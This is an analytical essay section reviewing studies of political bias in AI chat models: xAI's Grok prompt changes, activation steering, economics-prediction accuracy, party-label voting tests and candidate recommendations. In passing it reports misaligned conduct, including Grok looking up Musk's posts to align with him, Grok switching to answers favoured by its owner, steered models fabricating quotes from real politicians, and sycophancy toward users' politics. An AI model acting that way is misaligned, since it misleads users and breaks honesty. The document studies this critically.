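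The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11 more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly those on government and the economy, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

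The result for July 11 is mainly a test of weaker deference, because the prompt that day told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly but did not permit it to be politically incorrect. xAI had temporarily withdrawn that permission after Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and restored it only on July 15. The permission should affect answers about discrimination more than answers about taxes, so the opposite pattern would seem to count against harm avoidance if the permission had been in force.

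On this reading, the result modestly supports deference as a cause of the lean on economic questions, and the social answers may have stayed on the left because harm avoidance was still in place. That doesn't explain why many of them moved further left. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as Grok saying on July 8 that the number of genders was potentially infinite but on July 11 that there were two.

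The net shift is also uncertain. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that far to the right about one time in six. The shifts on individual questions may still be real, since the Times examined thousands of answers.

Grok's answers to one of the factual questions show more directly how deference can matter. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two statements could both be true, because one concerns deaths and the other incidents, but Grok had switched to the comparison that suited its owner.

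xAI changed several other things at about the same time. PolitiFact notes that Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9. The published prompts may not have been complete either, since Willison, a software developer, found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic answers was missing from the versions it had released. Replaying old prompts through the API removes some of these difficulties, provided that the same model answered each time and that the prompts were the ones users' questions had really come with.

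Grok 4 also looked up what its owner thought. When the news agency AFP asked it whether humans should colonise Mars, it began by searching for Musk's latest posts on the subject, SpaceDaily reports. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for those of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. In such cases Grok still deferred, but to a different authority.

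Musk's stated aims make it harder still to draw conclusions about the norms. New England Public Media (2025) describes how Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then answered "low fertility rates", which matched his own view. When a company adjusts instructions until it likes the answers, the results don't show what happens when a norm is removed.

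The wording of the instructions is also a problem because, in the United States, complaints about biased media and praise for political incorrectness are more common on the right. Such phrases could cue a model to sound conservative without making it any less deferential to experts or careful about harm. A cleaner experiment would change only one thing in the prompt, adding an instruction to ignore who endorses a claim, worded without politically coloured language.

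The episode does show that a few sentences of instructions can change many answers without retraining. The Decoder also reports that a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those from ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Chinese and conservative developers

That similarity between companies bears on the popular explanation that American developers pass on their own liberal politics. DeepSeek's model and Gab's Arya both leaned left in the Washington Post's test, although DeepSeek is Chinese and Gab is on the American right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of its eight models averaged between 19 and 39, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family at about 26. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right of zero, but its answers varied so much that the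 difference was not significant.

Local politics doesn't explain DeepSeek's answers well either. A Chinese company might find public health care uncontroversial, but DeepSeek's model also argued against the death penalty, which the Chinese state uses.

These cases count against the idea that a model leans left only if its developer does, but they don't rule out indirect American influence. Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English text, and smaller companies often start from another company's open model. New models frequently learn from answers written by existing chat models, so a lean that began with American raters could pass to a model whose developer doesn't share it. The cases are compatible with both norms, since a Chinese or conservative company also wants accurate answers and has reasons to avoid scandal.

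### Changing a political direction inside a model

Some researchers alter the model's internal activity while it writes, rather than its training data or instructions. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She looked for a direction in that activity, meaning a weighted combination of its numbers, that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 of 32, the best direction gave the Republican tweet the higher score in about 94% of pairs with one tweet from each party. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64% of the time.

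If *h* is the activity at that layer and *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

removes the part of the activity that lies along the direction. To steer the model, Tam instead pushed the activity towards one party, by 15 to 30% of its overall size. She did this for 150 prompts on contested issues.

Steering changed factual claims as well as opinions. When steered left, the model continued a sentence about a $15 minimum wage by citing an Economic Policy Institute study in which about 41 million workers gained. When steered right, it cited a Cato Institute study in which the average family's cost was $1,200 a year. The steered model also made up statements by real politicians and doctors, usually ones whose politics matched the direction of the steering.

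Tam gives examples but doesn't measure accuracy. The examples show that the direction influences which facts and authorities the model presents, but not whether the model would get more questions with known answers wrong. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also used steering to shift models' political answers in several languages, but it doesn't settle whether steering makes models less accurate.

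Removing the direction comes closer to testing whether the lean reduces to the two norms. If deference to experts and avoidance of harm produce all of it, the lean should survive the removal of partisanship, whereas a partisan lean should disappear. The results were mixed. Without the direction, the model still warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread through the model's parameters, lie along other directions or re-emerge in later layers.

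Members of the two parties differ in topics, style and how they talk about experts, so the direction that separates their tweets could include some deference to experts along with partisanship. The direction also doesn't reliably control the model's position. When Tam used it to push the model to the right on a prompt about adding justices to the Supreme Court, the model defended a larger court as constitutional.

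Graham and colleagues measured accuracy after further political training in only one subject, school mathematics, where their models' scores stayed within one percentage point of the original's. Yet one of the right-trained models claimed that individual genetic differences explain 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and White IQ scores, a claim the original model had dismissed. Mathematics has no obvious political side, so the stable scores are weak evidence of whether a political lean distorts facts that one party would rather deny.

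## Questions where experts favour the right-coded answer or give none

A model that follows experts should agree with them as readily when their answer suits the right as when it suits the left. Economics is a good test because economists have measured the effects of many disputed policies, and some results favour the right while others favour the left. No finding can settle some other questions, such as abortion, so a model that takes a side on them must be getting its answer from something other than expert findings.

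### Contested findings in economics

The most thorough test so far seems to be *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, by researchers in South Korea and Hong Kong. They used published results that Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) had collected for *EconCausal* from five leading economics journals and three in finance. Each entry gives a cause, an outcome, a paragraph about the setting and the direction of the effect that the original study reported. One entry concerns a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The model reads about the setting and predicts whether the outcome rose, fell, showed no significant change or changed in mixed ways.

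The team identified the politically contested findings by asking four language models, without giving them the actual result, what a supporter of government intervention would expect and what a supporter of free markets would expect. A finding counted as contested if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed, as they might on whether a higher corporate tax rate reduces business investment. That left 1,056 of the 10,490 findings, and in 878 of them one side's expectation was correct. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%. They could already see the labels, though, which made the task easier than classifying the findings from scratch.

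The team then tested 20 models, 13 closed and 7 open (anyone can download an open model's parameters). Below, a *pro-intervention finding* is one that matched what the intervention side expected, and a *pro-market finding* is one that matched what the market side expected.

| Models | Accuracy on 507 pro-intervention findings | Accuracy on 371 pro-market findings | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
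| Closed | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
| Open | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the pro-intervention findings. The other three were less accurate on them: Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3. On the 178 contested findings that matched neither side's expectation, the published averages imply that the closed models were right only about a fifth of the time. Models are generally poor at recognising that a policy had no clear effect. In their own tests, Lee and colleagues found an average accuracy of 19% when the original study reported no significant effect.

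The researchers conclude that models are systematically less reliable when the evidence favours the right. A left-wing partisan would produce a similar pattern, but a gap in accuracy can also arise without partisanship.

### What guessing by base rate would produce

The findings matched the pro-intervention side's expectation in 507 of the 878 cases (57.7%). Among the models' predictions that matched one side's expectation, 59.5% favoured the pro-intervention side. The researchers report both numbers but treat the accuracy gap as their main result.

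Suppose 507 findings are pro-intervention and a model predicts that result 507 times, but 150 of those predictions are wrong because the findings were pro-market. The model must then have missed 150 pro-intervention findings, since it correctly predicted only 357 of the 507.

| | Model predicts the pro-intervention result | Model predicts the pro-market result | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
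| Pro-intervention findings | 357 | 150 | 507 | 70.4% |
| Pro-market findings | 150 | 221 | 371 | 59.6% |
| Total | 507 | 371 | 878 | 65.8% |

This model makes the same number of errors in each direction, yet it is 10.8 points more accurate on the pro-intervention findings. The reason is that 150 errors are a larger share of 371 than of 507. More generally, if *a* is the number of errors towards intervention and *b* the number towards the market, the model predicts the pro-intervention result 507 − *b* + *a* times, which equals 507 only when *a* = *b*. The accuracy gap is

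$$\left(1-\frac{b}{507}\right)-\left(1-\frac{a}{371}\right)=\frac{a}{371}-\frac{b}{507}$$

and it stays positive when *a* and *b* are equal.

The 20 real models averaged 70.3% and 59.8%, almost exactly the same as the invented model's scores. Balanced errors at the closed models' overall accuracy would give a gap of about 9.9 points, more than the actual 8.5. For the open models, balanced errors would give about 12.7 of the actual 14.2 points. These comparisons are approximate because real models could also answer "no effect" or "mixed", but they suggest that ideology explains little of the gap.

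The study's regression has the same weakness. It estimates that a pro-intervention result raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.46 without controls and by 0.41 after adjusting for the model, subfield, difficulty and direction of the effect. A regression on the invented model's answers would give 0.48, even though that model's errors are balanced.

The study's directional error score is more informative. It is the number of errors towards intervention minus the number towards the market, as a percentage of all errors. The invented model scores zero. Closed models average +2.3 and open models +7.3, so for every 100 errors an open model makes, on average about seven more favour intervention than favour the market. The two measures often conflict for individual models.

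| Model | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| Grok 3-mini | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.8 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +9.3 | −3.9 |
| Grok 4-1 Fast | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 10 points, but its errors are almost perfectly balanced. Llama 3.1-8B has a gap of 9 points even though its errors lean slightly towards the market. The closed models' average of +2.3 comes mostly from Grok 3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other eleven average only +0.4. When the team repeated the test with different prompts on 16 models, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Grok models, the closed models' average was between +0.4 and +2.0 and the open models' average was between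 +4.5 and +6.3.

Even a clearly positive score need not reflect partisan bias. A forecaster who knew only that 57.7% of such findings favour intervention would be right most often by always predicting that result, which would give an error score of +100. Models that know the research less well should rely more on such general expectations, which may be why the open models score higher.

The same numbers could also come from a model whose political lean happened to match the balance of the literature. Testing a subfield in which most findings favour the market would separate the two explanations. A model that had learned what economists usually find should predict pro-market results there, while a partisan one would still predict the opposite. It also matters whether the journals give a fair picture of the true effects, and the researchers say that they may not.

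### Difficulty, subfields and post-training

The team checked whether the pro-market findings were harder. GPT-5-mini rated the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, and the team matched the two kinds of findings by difficulty and subfield, which left 352 of each. After matching, 17 models still had a positive gap, the same number as before. The average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so difficulty, at least as GPT-5-mini rated it, explains little of the gap.

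After matching, the number of models with a positive error score rose from 15 to 18. This isn't necessarily stronger evidence of bias, because matching made the two kinds of finding equally common without changing the base rates the models had learned. The invented model from the table above gets 29.6% of pro-intervention findings and 40.4% of pro-market ones wrong. With 352 of each, it would make about 104 errors towards the market and 142 towards intervention, raising its error score from zero to about +15. The matched sample is a fair check on difficulty, but it can't rule out the base-rate explanation.

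The gap differs a lot by subfield. It is 20.2 points in health care and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, smaller in labour economics and financial regulation, and 1.0 in trade, which has just 38 findings. Aldahoul and colleagues found most models to the left of strong Democrats on health care, welfare and government spending, so political preference could also be affecting factual predictions on those topics. Base rates could also produce the difference. If 65 of every 100 health findings favoured intervention and a model made 17 errors in each direction, its accuracy would be 74% on those findings and 51% on the rest, a gap of more than 22 points. Error scores for each subfield would show which explanation is right.

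Two Qwen models that the team tested before and after post-training give stronger evidence of a real skew. Before post-training, both had accuracy gaps of 10 to 12 points but balanced errors, with scores of −2.0 for the 14-billion-parameter model and +1.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, the scores were +9.6 and +16.9. The base models seem to have learned roughly how often each kind of result occurs, and post-training moved their predictions towards intervention. This fits the broader finding that post-training strengthens the lean, although here it concerns facts rather than opinions. But both models come from one company, and the newest Claude and Gemini models in the study skew the other way.

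None of this strictly tests deference to experts, because one study's result is not a consensus. A model that deferred to the usual view among economists would sometimes be wrong because a particular study had found something unusual. A comparison with economists would help. If economists were also about ten points more accurate on the pro-intervention findings, the models' gap would look like ordinary professional judgment. Lee and colleagues asked three economists to predict results, but with only ten questions per task, which is far too few to measure such a difference.

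### Which economic outcomes count most

Economic policy also requires judgments about which consequences matter, and models might differ from economists on these without getting any fact wrong. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured those judgments with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once to work out how much each affects the verdict. He told GPT-4o mini to act as a finance minister, a central bank governor or another official, and to score a policy from 0 to 100. The policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform.

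Each policy came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast could take two values. This gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy and 640 in all, and the model scored each one 100 times. Because every combination occurs equally often, the effect of a forecast of higher inflation, for example, is the average score with it minus the average score without it.

| Outcome | The two forecasts | Effect of the higher value on the score |
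|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower or higher rate | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall or rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient falls or rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | Stable system or greater chance of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP or at 90% | −9.0 |
| Inflation | Near 2% or at 5% | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | Growth rises by 0.5 or by 2 points | +2.9 |

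The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, with higher values meaning more inequality. Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. All four also reacted most strongly to unemployment, and generally least to growth and inflation. He concludes that the models have what some may call a left-of-centre orientation.

Some of the ranking results from the study's design. Both growth forecasts are good news and differ by only 1.5 points, whereas the inequality forecasts differ by 4 points of the Gini coefficient, a very large change for a two-year period. Taken literally, the results imply that offsetting that rise in inequality would take about 7 extra points of growth, but two pairs of values chosen by the researcher are not good evidence of a considered trade-off.

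A norm against harm would predict much of this ranking. Unemployment, pollution and bank failures all hurt people, while growth is the only benefit on the list, and such a norm gives little weight to benefits. The high weight on financial risk also fits a harm norm better than a political preference, since neither party favours banking crises. Inequality fits a harm norm less well. The model deducted twice as many points for inequality as for inflation of 5%, even though that inflation makes most households poorer unless their incomes keep up, and inequality can rise without making anyone poorer. A left-wing preference predicts this, and so does a concern for fairness like the one in the models' moral judgments.

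The weights also depend on the role. As a central bank governor, GPT-4o mini deducted 12.9 points for higher inflation, compared with 5 to 6 in the other roles. Central bankers are supposed to care more about inflation, so the larger deduction seems to reflect some professional knowledge. In the stimulus scenario, GPT-4o deducted slightly more for high public debt than for higher inequality, although worry about debt is more right-coded.

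Chupilkin's experiment does not include a harm that the right emphasises more than the left does, such as a rise in crime. If it had, a model guided by harm should have weighed that harm about as heavily as pollution, and a left-wing partisan should have weighed it less.

### Rent control, nuclear power and modified crops

People who doubt that models are partisan often mention single questions on which experts disagree with much of the left. Rent control is the best-known example. Most economists have doubts about it, and support for it is left-coded in the United States, so a model whose answer matched the economists' view would be giving a right-coded answer. Scientists as a group have been more favourable to nuclear power than the general public, and Republicans have usually been more favourable than Democrats, although the gap between the parties has narrowed in recent years.

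There seems to be no systematic comparison of chat models' answers with expert opinion on either question. Anyone can ask a chatbot about rent control and get an answer that mentions economists' objections, but one conversation is weak evidence because results can depend on the prompt, as they did in the Washington Post's test. A useful test would ask separately whether rent control reduces the housing supply and whether a city should have it, since only the first answer can show disagreement with economists.

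Nuclear power would be a better test of harm avoidance. Nuclear plants have caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal plants, largely because coal pollutes the air. A norm of minimising deaths would therefore favour nuclear power over coal, while a norm of avoiding vivid dangers, such as Chernobyl, would not. If a model rejected nuclear power but accepted the figures on deaths, its answer would go against both scientific opinion and the death count, which would be hard to explain without a political preference or a bias towards dramatic risks.

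Some models' answers about genetically modified crops have been recorded. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether they supported various policies, wording each policy in two opposite ways. They included five topics on which they judged experts to have a stable consensus. For modified crops, they cite the National Academies of Sciences and the World Health Organization, among others, for the view that food made from them is safe.

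All four models rejected a ban on modified crops in food. Three of them also agreed that such crops should be allowed because they are safe to eat, but Claude Sonnet disagreed. The researchers write that every model's position matched the experts' on all these topics, but their table of votes contradicts this for Claude. Each vote was a single yes or no, so Claude may have objected to the blanket claim of safety rather than to the crops.

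Questions about genetically modified crops are also less useful than questions about rent control for detecting partisanship. Environmental groups on the left have led much of the opposition to these crops, but doubts about such food are common among American voters of both parties. The models' agreement with scientists on this issue shows that they do not simply adopt the position of environmental campaigners, but it is weaker evidence of whether they prefer Democrats' positions to Republicans'.

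### Tariffs

The party coding of tariffs changed while expert opinion stayed the same. Economists have long thought that tariffs usually do more harm than good to the country that imposes them. Before Donald Trump, Republican politicians generally favoured free trade more than Democrats did, and trade unions were among its main opponents. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique that includes a rerun of the Washington Post's test, notes that most Republicans of that time proudly cited the evidence against tariffs. Now that Trump's supporters favour tariffs, the Post's scoring treats scepticism about them as left-leaning.

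A model that says tariffs raise prices may count as left-leaning in 2026, though the same answer would have sounded Republican in 2012. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall included tariffs among the topics they put to American readers, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Readers saw a slant towards Democratic ideals in OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics and in Gemini 2.5 Pro on only six. Such counts depend partly on where the parties stood at the time of the survey.

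The models' recorded answers match the economists' view. In the voting study by Fulay and colleagues, all four models opposed higher tariffs on most imports and supported keeping tariffs low. Chupilkin's experiment gives slight further support. GPT-4o mini gave trade liberalisation an average score of 64.5, the highest of the five policies, even though all five policies came with the same sets of forecasts.

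On free trade, P, the left-coded answer, changes sign in the regression described earlier, while E, the expert answer, does not. If a model's answer stayed the same through the change, that would be good evidence that it was following the experts. But today's chat models all learned from text that includes the years after Trump changed his party's position, so their support for free trade fits both explanations. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2015, give it ordinary post-training and ask it about tariffs. If it leaned left on other topics but favoured low tariffs, it would be following economists against what was then the more left-coded view.

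Even without that experiment, the answers rule out the left-wing ideology of an old-fashioned trade unionist, who would support higher minimum wages, universal health care and protection for domestic industry. In the voting study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku supported the first two and opposed the third.

### The death penalty and abortion

The death penalty dispute is mainly about values, as Hall told Harrison, so deference to experts would not lead a model to take a side. If a model takes one anyway, its answer must come from harm avoidance, a political preference or something else it has learned.

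Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, made models choose a side on 107 disputed issues from Britannica's ProCon website, using six wordings for each issue. Five models, from Anthropic, Google and Meta, answered the full list. On average they opposed the death penalty 82% of the time. This is close to five-sixths (83.3%), so the models may have opposed it in five wordings and seemed to support it in the sixth, perhaps because that wording was flawed. Several other issues average exactly 83.3%.

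A harm-avoidance norm predicts this opposition to the death penalty well, since an execution certainly kills someone and its deterrent effect is unproven. A left-wing preference predicts the same answer, so the question does little to distinguish the two explanations, even though it comes up in almost every discussion of the lean. Training for accuracy probably didn't cause the opposition, because the truth-trained reward models described earlier leaned right on this topic.

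Abortion is more revealing because a harm norm does not settle it. People who count the death of a fetus as a serious harm will reach the opposite conclusion from people who count only harm to the woman. In the voting study, all four models opposed stricter regulation of abortion and supported making the law less restrictive. Harm avoidance supports these positions only if one already holds a particular view of the moral status of the fetus, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Deference to institutions may contribute, since leading American medical organisations oppose many restrictions on abortion, but their expertise covers the medical effects of a law, not the moral status of the fetus. In the test by Triedman and Shmatikov, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on abortion in 37.8% of cases and on gun control in 83.3%.

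The five models in that test also supported medical aid in dying 98.9% of the time. Harm avoidance could favour either side of that debate, so their near-unanimity suggests that they learned the answer, or how to weigh the harms, from a common source.

The voting study covered ten topics on which its researchers saw no expert consensus, including immigration, pensions, sex education and housing for the homeless. Four models each responded to two opposing statements per topic, giving 40 pairs of answers. In 32 pairs, the model gave the left-coded answer to both statements. The only consistently right-coded pair was GPT-4o mini's support for longer prison terms for violent crime. In the other seven, the model took no clear side, saying yes to both statements or no to both. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each policy would benefit society as a whole, which probably produced firmer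 positions than users would normally see.

A norm against harm could account for many of the 32, such as housing for the homeless and universal health care, but it explains the pattern across topics less well. Guns kill people directly, so a model trained to avoid harm should be especially far to the left on gun control. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models fell between the two parties on guns, but to the left of strong Democrats on welfare and government spending, where the harm is less direct. Most models also fell between the parties on immigration, where training against bigotry should have had a strong effect.

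In another part of the voting study, Fulay and colleagues had the models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The models first predicted how each person would vote, then estimated how each outcome would affect that person's welfare over time. The researchers calculated a vote from these estimates. On topics without a consensus, the votes moved towards the models' own default positions when long-term welfare counted most. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

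The same change moved votes towards the experts on climate and the other consensus topics, so in both cases the models predicted that people would benefit from the policies the models already favoured. A model that chooses what it estimates is best for people will give left-coded answers if those estimates are left-coded. Harm avoidance accurately describes this behaviour but doesn't explain where the estimates came from.

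Questions about political institutions come closer to ruling out both deference to experts and avoidance of harm as explanations. It's hard to say whom the Electoral College harms, and election experts can describe its effects but can't decide whether a country should keep it. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that in the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 endorsed replacing it with a national popular vote. The model also said that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which loosened limits on corporate spending in elections, should be overturned. Both answers are left-coded, and a political preference predicts them better than either norm does. The Post's 30-word limit helps explain why GPT-5.5 gave only one side, but not why that side was so regularly the left's. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce the Post's findings.

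This preference is weaker or less consistent in other models. Gemini and Claude gave opposing views on *Citizens United* in the same test, under the same word limit. In the test by Triedman and Shmatikov, Llama 3.1 405B always supported reparations for slavery, while Claude Opus 4 did so 17.8% of the time. Llama also always supported sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities, while Gemini 2.0 Flash supported them in 2.2% of its answers. Every model except Claude Opus 4, which was evenly split, consistently judged Ronald Reagan an effective president.

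## Party labels, candidates and the politics of the person asking

When GPT-5.5 endorsed a national popular vote, it may have been favouring the Democrats or expressing a view about how votes should count. The party-label test can distinguish between these explanations by changing only the party named. Party loyalty would give a model a reason to change its answer, but deference to experts and avoidance of harm would not. Changing the description of the person asking tests for sycophancy, which should move the answers towards that person's side.

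People often fail the party-label test. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people judged the same policy differently when it carried a party's name, and reacted more to the opposing party's name than to their own party's. But a label can be informative. Someone who reads only that a party wants to "reform the asylum procedure" can guess from the party's name what kind of reform it wants. In one of the studies the paper cites, people who had information about the policy gave that information at least as much weight as the label. A fair test should therefore show the model enough of the policy that the party's name adds little information.

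### The same motion from different parties

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) ran the party-label test on motions from three parliaments.

| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties named in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

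Each model voted for or against a motion with no party named, then voted again on the same text with each party in turn named as its source. In the Spanish test it could also abstain. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and six small open models, plus one model specialised in Norwegian and one in Spanish. If R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, the effect of naming party *x* over *n* motions is

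$$\text{EBI}(x) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i(x) - R_i(\text{no party})\right)$$

A score of −10 means that the model supported 10 fewer motions in every 100 when it read that they came from that party.

Most models' support fell when the prompt named a right-wing party. This happened with far-right parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox, and with mainstream ones, including the Dutch VVD, the Norwegian Conservatives and Spain's People's Party. The effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Increases in support for left-wing parties were smaller and less consistent. In the Dutch test, Llama 2 became more favourable to several left and centre-left parties, but also to BBB, an agrarian populist party. Chen and colleagues describe the effects in their text as mild, moderate or strong rather than giving percentages, so the size of the effects is hard to compare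 with the size of the lean itself.

Some of the changes have nothing to do with ideology. Mistral became less favourable to nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek's small model to almost every Spanish one, so naming any party at all seems to have lowered their support. Comparing two parties removes this problem, because the vote with no party named cancels out:

$$\text{EBI}(x) - \text{EBI}(y) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i(x) - R_i(y)\right)$$

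In this comparison, GPT-4o mini still reacts more strongly to right-wing parties than to the others. The lack of large increases for the left is weaker evidence, because if a model supports 85% of motions when no party is named, its support can rise by only 15 percentage points but fall by 85.

This is the most direct evidence so far of something like party feeling in chat models, and neither norm straightforwardly predicts it. A model trained to avoid bigotry might become wary of far-right parties, as the critic of the Washington Post's test suggested, but that would not justify treating a motion from the Norwegian Conservatives differently. To keep out persuasive language, the researchers gave the models only the part of each motion that calls for action, without the reasons for it. The party's name therefore added more information than it would have alongside the full motion.

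The model's votes may also depend on whether the motion fits the party. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. Chen and colleagues attributed every motion to every party, so many of the combinations must have been implausible. If most of the motions came from the left and centre, naming a right-wing party would create more mismatches, and a model that voted against mismatches would appear biased against the right.

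The Dutch and Norwegian datasets record who submitted each motion, so researchers could test whether a model is biased against the PVV or reacts to mismatches between a motion and the party named. If the model is biased against the PVV, adding the party's name should make it less favourable even to the PVV's own motions. If it reacts to mismatches, adding the name should have this effect mainly on motions from other parties.

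Evidence from newer models is more about attitudes to parties and politicians than votes on policies. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) reports that the associations of six frontier models strongly favour US Democrats over Republicans. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* cites a study of 14 models whose sentiment was neutral to positive towards Spain's Socialist leader and markedly negative towards the leader of Vox. A model could have such associations and still judge a policy on its merits, so current models also need to be tested by swapping the party labels on policies.

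### Choosing between candidates

Candidates differ in party, platform and record, so asking a model whom to vote for is a less controlled test than relabelling a motion. In Convovo's midterm study, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 mostly chose the Republican, but these results come only from press accounts of TechCrunch's reporting. Convovo does not seem to have published its data or a full description of its method, so its results need more caution than the others here.

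A forced choice can also make a moderate preference look extreme. Suppose a model compares two candidates on 25 issues and has a 70% chance of preferring the Democrat's position on each, independently of the others. If it names the candidate it prefers on more issues, it will name the Democrat in about 98% of races. GPT's 97% is therefore compatible with a moderate preference for left-coded policies and no attachment to the party. Researchers could test for attachment by inventing candidates and swapping their party labels while keeping their platforms fixed.

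The opposite results are still a problem for the claim that deference to experts and avoidance of harm explain everything. If both models followed the same norms and compared the same candidates, the norms could not explain why one chose nearly all the Democrats and the other nearly all the Republicans. A defender of the claim could reply that the models used different information. IBTimes UK reports that GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. If the models based their answers on whatever they found, they could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

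But trusting whatever a search returns is different from deferring to experts, and the models' choice of searches already favoured one side. Each model mostly looked up issues that the party it went on to choose usually prefers to campaign on. GPT also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, which neither deference to experts nor avoidance of harm would lead it to do. Grok more often looked up both. It was also more likely to name the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, such as allegations of sexual harassment, so its preference depended partly on the candidates.

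Grok's lean disappeared when Parikh switched off web search. It may also be unstable over time, since a year earlier the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) reported that Grok was recommending Democrats to users who showed it sample ballots. GPT kept its lean without search, so its preference seems to come from training. A harm-avoidance norm could produce that preference if GPT judged Republican policies more harmful almost everywhere, but Parikh didn't ask for the reasoning that would show whether it made that judgment.

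Models behave quite differently once a voter states a view. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on the part of a Japanese election in which voters choose a party rather than a person. Eleven parties were included, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito, and the researchers varied the gender, region and policy views of invented voters across 36,300 observations. Changing a voter's stance on a single policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, so the models were not recommending one party regardless of the voter's views.

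Many users also want answers that fit their own values. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat in California who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which ones best matched his values. Adapting to the user is part of that task, but it is harder to justify when the user asks for the model's own view.

### The same question from a different asker

Sycophancy could develop in post-training because raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites early work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can increase sycophancy. It also cites later work showing that larger models and models trained to follow instructions agree more with users who say they are liberal or conservative. If models respond to testers as though they were liberal, sycophancy could produce part of the measured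 lean.

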